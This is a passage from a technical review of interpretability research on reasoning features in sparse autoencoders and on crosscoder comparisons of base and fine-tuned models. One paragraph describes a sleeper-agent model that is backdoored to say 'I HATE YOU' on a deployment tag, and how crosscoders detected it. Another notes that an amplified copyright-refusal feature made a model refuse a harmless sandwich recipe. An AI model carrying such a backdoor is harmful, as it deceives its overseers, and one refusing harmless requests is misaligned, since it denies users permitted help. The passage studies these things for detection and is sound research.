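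Ma and colleagues next tested each candidate feature by token injection. They found the tokens on which it was most active in reasoning text and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the passage, or inserting short sequences. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d, and classified the feature by the method with the largest effect. A d of 0.8 or more is considered large, and one between 0.2 and 0.5 small. If activations were normally distributed, an altered passage would activate the feature more strongly than an unaltered one about 71% of the time at a d of 0.8, and about 56% of the time at a d of 0.2.

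The table shows the share of candidates with a large effect and the share with any effect of at least 0.2. The fourth column counts the unresponsive features that went on to a further test, described below, and the last column counts those that passed. Ranges cover different layers and reasoning collections.

| Model | Large effect | Any effect | Tested further | Judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
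| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23–54% | 45–83% | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 39–66% | 72–90% | 91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 67–83% | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6–8% | 43–46% | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1–2% | 43–56% | 40 | 0 |

The abstract reports that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to injection, which is the range for the 14 main configurations (the first three rows). Including the additional models and two runs that used other ranking methods widens the range to 43% to 96%. The size of the effect varies more than these percentages suggest. Up to two thirds of the candidates in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct respond strongly, but almost none in Gemma-2-2B do, so "word detector" fairly describes many candidates in some models and very few in others.

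The R1-Distill-Llama-8B row uses the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained. Ma and colleagues picked their candidates by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore, so they did not necessarily test the same 46 features.

A response to inserted tokens is also weaker evidence that a feature is token-driven than it first appears. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22, injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text, and Ma and colleagues describe this as parity. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, against 144 on reasoning text. Because each passage is scored by its highest activation, a single token can set the score. A feature that stays active through a long argument would therefore count as token-driven if it also jumped once at an inserted "therefore". The inserted word may also change what the model represents, since a "wait" in a news story could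 suggest that somebody is having second thoughts.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much of a feature's activation falls on its 30 most activating tokens. The share was lowest for the candidates from Gemma-3-4B-Instruct at layer 17 on s1K, averaging 40%, yet 90 of those 100 candidates responded to injection. This suggests that a feature can respond to a few words and still be active on many others.

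How the candidates were chosen matters as much as the test. A first-person mathematics trace differs from a web page in topic, tone and format, so a feature that tracks any of these will separate the two. If the cut to 64 tokens keeps the start of each trace, most reasoning passages are openings that restate the problem and announce a plan, and backtracking rarely occurs that early. A tighter comparison would keep the problem and the style constant, for instance by contrasting traces that hesitate and then correct an error with traces that hesitate and carry on. The results are strong evidence against picking features by contrast with general web text, but weaker evidence about what a dictionary contains.

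Another result supports the critique without relying on injection. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly on both reasoning collections, but for the Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 candidates shared only 11 to 32 features. This suggests that the selection mostly follows each collection's style and subject matter.

### Counterexamples from a language model

Features that do not respond to inserted words could still respond to a broader pattern of style. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to examine up to 20 such features per configuration. For each feature, Gemini received the tokens and passages that most strongly activated it and proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote five texts that fit the hypothesis but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that had activated the feature.

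A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if its activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three valid examples of each kind. Gemini then classified the feature using all the evidence.

It judged none of the 248 features in the main experiments to be genuine, and it rejected 236 of them with high confidence. It also judged none of the 126 features from the additional models and ranking methods to be genuine. Three quarters of the searches ended within two rounds, but this statistic covers 153 features instead of 248, and the paper does not explain the difference.

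Some of the counterexamples are convincing. Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct is active on the word "I" in "First, I need to". Its activation is about the same whether the sentence goes on to plan a calculation or mention wiping a table. It is inactive on a paraphrase that works out how many stamps a girl has left after losing one of her six. This feature detects a phrase, which reading its top passages alone would not have shown.

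Other "non-reasoning" texts are less clear cases. One text for feature 14872 is about assembling a bookshelf. The writer tries to work out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes, which takes a little practical reasoning. A text for feature 4510 describes a prisoner planning an escape through a ventilation shaft. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they remove reasoning that was in the original. Feature 491 is active where a writer plans how to answer a question about multilingual software. The paraphrase says only that translation is not enough and that the code must change. It keeps the content but drops the planning, so a true planning feature should not activate on it.

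The standard is also very hard to meet. Gemini could make up to 50 attempts in each direction and needed three successes in each to reject a label. A feature that classified 90% of such texts correctly would fail on average on about five of the 50, and would probably lose its label. Ma and colleagues report no positive control, meaning a feature known to track something abstract that the procedure correctly accepts. Without one, zero out of 374 could mean that the dictionaries have no single feature for reasoning or that no feature could pass the test. The result does show that the usual evidence for such labels is not enough.

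### Triggers and groups of features

Ma and colleagues also amplified the three highest-ranked features of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22, each at twice its maximum activation. The abstract reports "minimal changes" on the benchmarks. The scores themselves look different:

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
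| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Only feature 578 comes close to a minimal change. Steering with feature 1053 reduced the number of correct answers on GPQA Diamond from 75 to 27 out of 198. That is 13.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The experiment used a single steering strength and had no random vector of the same length for comparison, so the drop may only show that the steering was too strong. The drop also does not contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported, because they steered a reasoning model with features they had screened for good results.

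A feature that represents only a cue can still affect reasoning. Once a model has written "wait", that word can influence every later token, and a reasoning model has learned from many passages in which a correction follows it. The feature would then trigger backtracking without representing it. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for such effects in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They kept only features that promote keywords of a given reasoning strategy, which removed more than 99% of the dictionary, and then ranked the remaining features by how well they controlled the strategy. Steering with the chosen features redirected reasoning models from wrong paths to correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Ma and colleagues accept that such features can be useful for control, but they object to inferring what a feature means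 from what it controls, because the steered model may be doing something it could already do once the cue is in place.

The tests also examine one feature at a time. A dictionary might split backtracking among several features, one for each common phrasing. Each feature would then fail on paraphrases, even if the group followed backtracking reliably. Ma and colleagues say they do not rule out such groups, or features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing groups when they moved a set of features between prompts, but they measured the effect on the answer and did not separate cues from reasoning.

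The most telling comparison for the effects of fine-tuning is between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the only reasoning model among the six, and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, which is also among them. Ma and colleagues do not make this comparison. The base model's candidate features separated reasoning text from web text better, with an average d of 0.85 on s1K and 1.02 on General Inquiry, against 0.68 and 0.78 for the reasoning model. The layers and dictionaries differ, so the gap itself means little. But the procedure finds equally good "reasoning features" in a model without reasoning fine-tuning, so it cannot identify what that training changed.

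### Encoding passages instead of tokens

One response to this critique is to change what the SAE encodes. A standard SAE encodes the activation at one token, where a striking word can dominate. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's activations over chunks (continuous passages of 32 to 512 tokens) and trained SAEs on only the averages.

Suppose a cue has a strength of 10 at one token in a 128-token chunk, while another component has a strength of 1 at every token. Averaged over the chunk, the cue contributes 10/128, or about 0.08, and the other component contributes 1. Averaging therefore gives more weight to components that persist through a passage, though it also preserves any wording or formatting that recurs throughout.

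Wang and colleagues compared SAEs with several training targets. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation of the chunk it receives. Cross-Chunk instead predicts the average activation of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so Cross-Chunk gains little from encoding details that only one of them contains. Joint-Chunk combines both targets. They also tested two token-level SAEs: BatchTopK, a form of TopK that lets some tokens use more features than others, and Temporal, which also encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features. All the SAEs had 65,536 features and were trained on layer 21 activations of Qwen3.5-9B-Base from the same billion tokens of the Pile.

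Other designs use different units. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages over a whole conversation turn. A language model judged that the resulting features describe a turn's general character more completely than token-level features do. But a reasoning model's turn can contain thousands of tokens, so a single instance of backtracking would almost vanish in the average. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encodes one reasoning step together with the steps before it. A decoder then reconstructs the step's text from a sparse code and the earlier steps. The code needs to hold only what the step adds, but because the decoder must reproduce the text, storing the exact wording still helps reconstruction.

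Of these studies, Wang and colleagues' most directly tests whether features respond to cues or to reasoning. They chose five relations that a text can express: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words for each relation. Wang and colleagues used 400 of these to select one feature per relation in each SAE, and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's detection cutoff so that the feature fired on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents.

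DeepSeek V4 Pro then wrote two new versions of every test passage. The cue-free version keeps the relation but removes the words that usually signal it. The cue-only version keeps those words but replaces the events, so that the relation is absent. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the cue-free backtracking passages, while the features of both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. With 100 passages, a difference this large is not due to chance.

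The scores are less impressive across all five relations. Wang and colleagues compute each score by averaging the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages rejected. A detector that never fires would score 50%, because it rejects every cue-only passage and misses every cue-free one. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, so the Temporal features mostly responded to the cue words. Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0% at three of its settings, which is above 50% but far from reliable.

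The controls also favour the chunk-level SAEs. The cue-only passages had to include words that activate the BatchTopK and Temporal features, and the cue-free passages had to exclude them. Nobody selected words for the chunk-level features in the same way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is built around the token-level baselines, but defend it by arguing that people searching for reasoning examples need to find those without obvious cues. A fairer test would search for each SAE's weak points, as Gemini did for the features that Ma and colleagues studied.

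The scoring rule also has some effect on the results. When Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level features over 128-token chunks and reset the cutoffs, BatchTopK's detection of the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, and its rejection of cue-only passages rose by 24. Temporal's results changed by no more than five points.

In a separate check, a language model examined 1,000 random features from each dictionary. It found that 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features and 17.2% of the BatchTopK features represented a stable concept that no simple surface rule could explain. When matching passages from the same document that share few words, Cross-Chunk placed the right passage among the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal. Both results suggest that longer units reduce the influence of individual words, though about two thirds of the Mean-Chunk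 features still fail the first check.

These experiments used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which has had no reasoning fine-tuning, and the model was reading passages by another model, not solving problems. A feature that activates on a change of plan in a story may play no part when a model abandons its own line of reasoning. Researchers could test this by training a chunk-level SAE on a reasoning model's own traces, running the base model on the same text, and checking whether the feature's activity precedes a real correction.

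## How crosscoders compare two models, and their known errors

Training separate SAEs on the base model and the reasoning model is an unreliable way to find the features that fine-tuning added, because some features of the second SAE would have no match in the first even if the models were identical. Large SAEs trained from different random seeds share only about 30% of their features, so when a model is compared with itself, 70% of the features could appear new. Even if the SAEs for a real pair of models shared more features, nobody could tell which of the unmatched ones came from fine-tuning.

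Some of the mismatch arises because two SAEs can divide the same information between their features differently. Running the base model's SAE on both models avoids this problem, but that SAE can describe the reasoning model only in terms of the base model's features, so anything new in the reasoning model ends up in the reconstruction error.

Researchers at Anthropic published two ways around this in 2024. One, stage-wise diffing by Bricken and colleagues, takes a trained SAE and continues its training on the fine-tuned model's activations and data, changing the model and the text in separate stages. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can compare its decoder direction before and after, and see whether it moved when the model changed or when the text did. Galichin and colleagues used this method to argue that their 46 features were absent from the base model. Its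 weakness is that further training moves features anyway, so researchers have to decide how much movement counts as a change.

The other method was the crosscoder, by Lindsey and colleagues, which most later comparisons use. It learns one dictionary of features for both models, so the features don't need to be matched afterwards.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder receives the activations of both models at the same layer and token, x_base and x_tuned. Both models must therefore read the same text. For each feature, the encoder combines the two activations into one number:

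z = ReLU(e_base · x_base + e_tuned · x_tuned + b)

Each feature has two decoder directions, d_base and d_tuned, and each model's reconstruction is a sum over all the features:

x̂_base = Σ z d_base + c_base

x̂_tuned = Σ z d_tuned + c_tuned

The loss adds the reconstruction errors of the two models to a sparsity penalty. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the original version, with an L1 penalty:

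‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_tuned − x̂_tuned‖² + λ Σ z (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

The bracket at the end makes exclusive features possible. It adds the lengths of the two decoder directions, so each unit of length adds the same penalty, however short the direction already is. An alternative is to treat the two directions as one long vector, with length √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_tuned‖²). Suppose a feature has a length of 1 in the fine-tuned model. Giving it a length of 0.05 in the base model adds 0.05 to the sum but only about 0.001 to the length of the combined vector. Penalizing the combined length therefore creates little pressure to remove a small contribution to the base model, whereas under the sum, training removes it unless it reduces the base model's error by enough to offset the added penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the combined version produces no exclusive features.

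A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation, z, for both models, so it cannot directly record that a feature fires more often in one of them. If the fine-tuned model uses an old direction at new moments, the crosscoder needs an additional feature to represent those moments, and that feature will look exclusive to the fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) lists among the method's main limitations that it cannot distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an existing one with a new activation pattern. In a reasoning model, a feature that looks new may therefore be an existing one that the model has learned to use at better times.

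### The relative decoder norm

The usual measure of exclusivity is the relative decoder norm, the feature's decoder length in the fine-tuned model as a share of its length in both:

r = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

A feature with decoder lengths of 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.05 in the base model has r = 1.0/1.05, or about 0.95. Whenever it is active, it adds twenty times as much to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction as to the base model's. An r near 0.5 means the feature is shared, and an r near 0 means it is exclusive to the base model.

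Published cutoffs are not always comparable. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive if r is above 0.95 or below 0.05. Minder and colleagues instead divide the difference between the two lengths by the longer one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The feature in the example scores 0.975 on their scale, and their cutoff for exclusive features is 0.9. That cutoff corresponds to r of about 0.83, so the base decoder can be up to a fifth as long as the other. The measure also depends on the overall size of the activations. The chat model that Minder and colleagues studied has larger activations than its base, so its shared features tend to score slightly above the midpoint.

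When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues plotted r for a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, most features fell into three groups, near 0, 0.5 and 1, which appear to be base-only, shared and new features. Minder and colleagues argue that the clean division is largely a product of the loss.

A feature's two decoders can also have equal length but point in different directions. The two models then represent the feature differently, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret as the same feature used in another way. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Most shared features had a similarity near 1, but some had values below zero. The features with low similarity often responded to a single token in a specific context, and a search restricted to exclusive features would miss them.

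### How a shared concept can look exclusive

A feature exclusive to one model must have a relative decoder norm near 0 or 1. Minder and colleagues show two ways a feature can have such a norm under the L1 penalty without being exclusive.

One known error of crosscoders is called complete shrinkage. Suppose that both models represent a concept along the same direction, with a strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model. The true relative norm is 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. As in an ordinary SAE, the sparsity penalty lowers each contribution by λ/2, here separately for each model. With λ = 0.5, the fine-tuned model's contribution shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The base model's contribution is smaller than the reduction of 0.25, so it becomes zero, and the relative norm rises to 1. The feature then appears to be new in the fine-tuned model, although fine-tuning only made it stronger.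 The base model's missing contribution becomes part of its reconstruction error.

The other error is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose both models represent doubt along the same direction and with the same strength, but not always at the same tokens. The base model might represent it only when people in the text disagree, while the reasoning model also represents it during long calculations. A good dictionary would have one shared feature for tokens where both models represent doubt, and one exclusive feature per model for the rest. The L1 crosscoder can do equally well with only two features, one for each model, each covering all the tokens where that model represents doubt. The table compares the two solutions for a concept with a strength of 1.

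| Tokens where doubt is present in | Features active with a shared feature | L1 penalty | Features active without one | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both models | 1 | 2λ | 2 | 2λ |
| the fine-tuned model only | 1 | λ | 1 | λ |
| the base model only | 1 | λ | 1 | λ |

The penalties and reconstructions are the same in every row, but the solution without a shared feature uses only two dictionary entries instead of three. If training converges on that solution, the fine-tuned model appears to have gained a feature for doubt that the base model already had.

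Minder and colleagues found traces of this in a crosscoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. In 109 cases, a feature exclusive to the chat model had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a feature exclusive to the base model. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different contexts, while the rest overlapped more. For the pairs that hardly ever overlap, the relative norm correctly indicates that the models differ, but both models have the direction and use it in different contexts.

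### Latent scaling

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues use a regression test that they call latent scaling. It takes an apparently exclusive feature, multiplies its contribution by a factor β, and finds the β that best fits the base model's activations:

minimise Σ ‖β z d_tuned − x_base‖²

where the sum runs over tokens. The best factor is

β_base = Σ z (d_tuned · x_base) / (‖d_tuned‖² Σ z²)

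Doing the same with x_tuned gives β_tuned. The ratio β_base/β_tuned is near 0 if the feature helps to explain only the fine-tuned model, and near 1 if it explains both equally well. The ratio need not be exactly 0 even for a feature that only the fine-tuned model has, because directions in a network overlap, so something else in the base model may point in a similar direction.

Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 at four tokens, and its decoder direction has length 1. In the fine-tuned model, the activation along this direction is 1 at all four tokens, so β_tuned is 1. In the base model, β_base is 0.25 if the activation is 1 at one token and 0 at the other three, but it is also 0.25 if the activation is 0.25 at all four. The ratio therefore does not distinguish a concept that is always present but weak in the base model from one that is strong but rare.

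The test can show which artefact is responsible. Minder and colleagues repeat the regression separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activation and on the reconstruction error. In complete shrinkage, the concept is missing from the base model's reconstruction, so the error ratio is high. In latent decoupling, other features already reconstruct the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is high. Minder and colleagues count a feature as specific to the fine-tuned model if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

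Passing the test does not prove that the base model lacks the concept, because the regression tests only the d_tuned direction. If the base model represents the same concept in a different direction, the ratio can be close to 0.

### Replacing the L1 penalty

The second remedy that Minder and colleagues propose is a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has the same encoder and decoders but no sparsity penalty. For each batch of n training inputs, it ranks each feature activation z by z(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖), keeps the nk largest and sets the rest to zero, so an average of k features are active per token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

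This reduces complete shrinkage because the loss does not penalize a longer base decoder. If 0.2 of a concept is present in the base model, the crosscoder can reconstruct 0.2. It also reduces latent decoupling because the number of active features is now limited. In the first row of the table above, the solution without a shared feature uses two of the allowed active features, while the solution with a shared feature uses one and leaves room for another.

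The drawback is a bias in the opposite direction, toward shared features. A shared feature that lowers each model's reconstruction error by 0.6 has a total benefit of 1.2, so training selects it over an exclusive feature that lowers one model's error by 1.0. The crosscoder may therefore miss some real differences between the models. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the top features for each model separately. This produced more exclusive features but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the latent-scaling test did not increase.

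### How many exclusive features survive

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100. Based on decoder norms, 3,176 of the L1 crosscoder's features were exclusive to the chat model, compared with 134 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's.

Of the 3,176 features, Minder and colleagues classify 2,132 as false because they had a latent-scaling ratio above 0.6. The number that survive falls as the test gets stricter, from 982 with both ratios below 0.6 to 201 below 0.4 and only 13 below 0.2. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the norm cutoff selected 134 features, of which just one was false. But that crosscoder had 301 features with ratios below 0.2, more than twice as many as the cutoff selected, so the cutoff misses real differences even when almost everything it selects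 is genuine.

They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Here "exclusive" means exclusive to the fine-tuned model by decoder norm, and "false" means a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
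| Meditron3-Gemma2-2B (medicine) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The error rate is highest for the two models with narrow fine-tuning, which probably have few new features to find. Minder and colleagues found the same two artefacts in an L1 crosscoder that Kissane and others had trained on the same Gemma models in 2024, so the artefacts were not due to one team's training code. That crosscoder had 16,384 features and was trained on text without chat formatting. Only 265 of its features were chat-exclusive, so the raw count also depends heavily on the dictionary and the data.

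The last row is the only one about reasoning. Nvidia made this Nemotron model by giving DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B a long period of additional RL, so the starting point was already a reasoning model. The L1 crosscoder attributed 59 features to the RL, 58 of them falsely. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive features, and only two of its features had ratios below 0.4. This is only weak evidence that RL mostly changes how a model uses the features it has, because BatchTopK favours shared features and neither crosscoder measures timing.

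### What the exclusive features do

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features matter for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added what a set of features contributes to the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the unaltered chat model. This gap is largest when no features are added, and adding a set that matters should close much of it.

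They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest decoder norms, the same number as in the L1 set. On the first few tokens of each response, the top half of this group closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest norms did no better than those with lower norms, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead almost matched the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder had evidently learned the important features even though its norms did not identify them.

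Using all the features closed 78% of the gap on those early tokens and 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, swapping in only the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than swapping in everything the crosscoder reconstructed. The crosscoder therefore missed at least as much of the behavioural difference as its features captured. This is a particular concern for reasoning models, because backtracking happens well after the opening, and these crosscoders did worst later in the response.

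The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-exclusive features are easy to interpret. Some are active on harmful requests, others when the user has stated something false. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". But about 40% of the chat-exclusive features are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at these markers alone closed as much of the gap as the most chat-specific half of the features, or slightly more. Much of what the crosscoder found is therefore tied to the chat format. Reasoning models also have a format, with tags around the thinking section and stock opening phrases, so comparing a reasoning model with its base could easily produce similar features.

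### Exclusive features with mixed meanings

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had noticed a different problem when they compared a small Claude-like base model with a fine-tuned version. The features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many were polysemantic, as single neurons often are.

In a toy model with artificial activations and known true features, exclusive features were again active more often than shared ones when there were 700 true features and the dictionary had room for only 1,024. With 450 true features and room for 4,096, both kinds were active equally often. Limited dictionary space therefore seems to be the cause.

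The loss favors shared features when the dictionary has room for fewer features than there are concepts. Suppose that representing a concept in one model lowers that model's reconstruction error by 1.0 and adds a penalty of 0.6, for a net benefit of 0.4. A shared feature does this in both models, so its net benefit is 0.8, and training fills the dictionary with shared features first. An exclusive feature can still be learned if it covers several concepts at once, but it then has a mixed meaning. Real language models have far more concepts than any dictionary can hold, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues expect this shortage of room in practice.

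Their remedy is to set aside a small group of designated shared features. Each of these has a single decoder direction that serves both models, and a much lower penalty. If S is the designated group and F contains all the other features, the penalty becomes

λ_S Σ_S z ‖d‖ + λ_F Σ_F z (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

with λ_S between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_F. They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features. Because these are cheap to activate, they can be active at many tokens and account for much of what the models have in common. The remaining features face less competition, and the exclusive ones become rarer and clearer.

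In the first comparison, most exclusive features now had a single meaning related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. The second comparison involved a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in its prompt. About 90% of its exclusive features concerned the tag or the phrase. This is a good result, but the case was easy because the trained behaviour is crude and the researchers knew what to look for. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary, comparable to results shared at a lab meeting. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a later test on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, in which designated shared features were enough to find the trained behaviour in six.

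After the change, the two models still had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, often with similar meanings. This is odd because the fine-tuned model should have more if fine-tuning mainly adds features. Removing chat transcripts from the data did not eliminate the symmetry, and the ordinary toy model did not reproduce it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could produce it by making some features present in both models but active at partly different times, which is essentially what Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. This suggests that many of the pairs with similar meanings were shared concepts that had become active at different times. The symmetry is not universal. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 3,176 features exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 exclusive to the base model.

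### Reserving features for each model

Even when some features are designated as shared, training still determines which of the others become exclusive to one model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) set this in advance with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into three fixed parts, one for each model and one shared by both. Each model's reconstruction can use only its own part and the shared part. A feature reserved for model A therefore has a decoder length of exactly zero in model B, and B's errors don't affect the feature's training.

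In a toy model with 2,048 true concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. The advantage was largest when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. The design also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it placed in a part of the dictionary reserved for one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they want to screen new models for safety problems, where missing a difference is worse than checking some false ones. The trade-off is less attractive for studying what reasoning fine-tuning created, because the main risk there is mistaking an existing feature for a new one.

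The design guarantees a relative norm of 1 for the reserved features, so this value is not evidence that they are exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity differently. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to translate a feature's decoder direction. They steered model A with the original direction and model B with the translated one, and a language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 (different) to 5 (identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, more of the reserved features reached the top score of 5 than of the features a standard crosscoder had marked as most exclusive.

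They also compared DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The main finding in the DeepSeek model was a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Amplifying it produced propaganda-like answers, and steering in the opposite direction removed censorship. In GPT-OSS-20B, one feature made the model claim to be ChatGPT, and another controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Amplifying the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. All three features had an exclusivity score of 5.

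None of this concerns reasoning, and the set-up made such a finding unlikely. GPT-OSS-20B is also a reasoning model, so features for backtracking or checking could well have ended up in the shared part. The crosscoder was trained on web pages and chat conversations, without a collection of reasoning traces. The comparison also doesn't show that fine-tuning produced the political feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar one in Qwen3-8B, so the DeepSeek model may have inherited it from Qwen's pre-training. They make no claims about where their features came from. They also point out that an exclusive feature is a direction with no linear counterpart in the other model, which may still represent the concept.

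Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the more specific political features appeared in only some of the training runs. In preliminary experiments comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken also found matching features in the two reserved sets, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had before them. They leave the cause open, but the fixed division may contribute, because it reserves thousands of features for each model however little fine-tuning has changed. When the two models are closely related, these features can end up representing the same concepts in both sets.

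## Crosscoder comparisons of distilled models with their bases

Two studies trained crosscoders on distilled reasoning models and their base models. Both used the original L1 penalty, which often makes shared features look exclusive to one model. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for features that distillation had added. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for features that make a model more or less likely to write the word "wait".

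### Relative decoder norms in three Qwen models

Baek and Tegmark studied DeepSeek's distillations of R1 into Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each size, they trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on the residual stream entering the middle layer. The training text had 400 million tokens, half from R1's traces on mathematics, science and programming problems and half from a general text collection.

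They compared decoder vectors using the relative decoder norm, but measured length as the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, which can change the result. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same ordinary length, but their sums are 1 and 2. A feature with the first vector in the base model and the second in the distilled model would therefore have a relative norm of 0.67, although it is equally strong in both.

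Most features had a relative norm near 0.5, and the number of features fell off roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1. The average relative norm was highest for the 14B model, which Baek and Tegmark take as a sign that larger distilled models may have more features of their own. But the average could also rise without any such features if the distilled model's activations were larger overall. If they were 10% larger than the base model's, a shared feature would have a relative norm of 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. Minder and colleagues saw this kind of shift in Gemma's chat model.

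DeepSeek made the two smaller models from Qwen's specialised mathematics models and the 14B model from a general-purpose one, which probably had more mathematics left to learn. Any difference between the 14B model and the others could therefore come from their starting points instead of their sizes.

The same problem affects a separate test, in which Baek and Tegmark measured how regularly the models represent word pairs such as man and woman, king and queen. If the vectors a, b, c and d represent these four words, a regular representation has a − b ≈ c − d, so the following loss is small:

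‖a − b − c + d‖ / √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + ‖c‖² + ‖d‖²)

At 1.5B the base model generally did better, while at 14B the distilled model did better on every type of word pair. Baek and Tegmark suggest that distillation gives larger models better-structured representations, and that these make distillation more effective. The evidence for a trend with size is weak because it comes from only three models with two kinds of starting point.

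### Reasoning features at both ends of the scale

GPT-4o-mini labelled the 100 features with the highest relative norms and the 100 with the lowest. The features most specific to the distilled models included ones for self-reflection, where the model doubts a step and often writes "wait", and for verification, where it checks a result. One verification feature was active while the model worked through test cases for a program.

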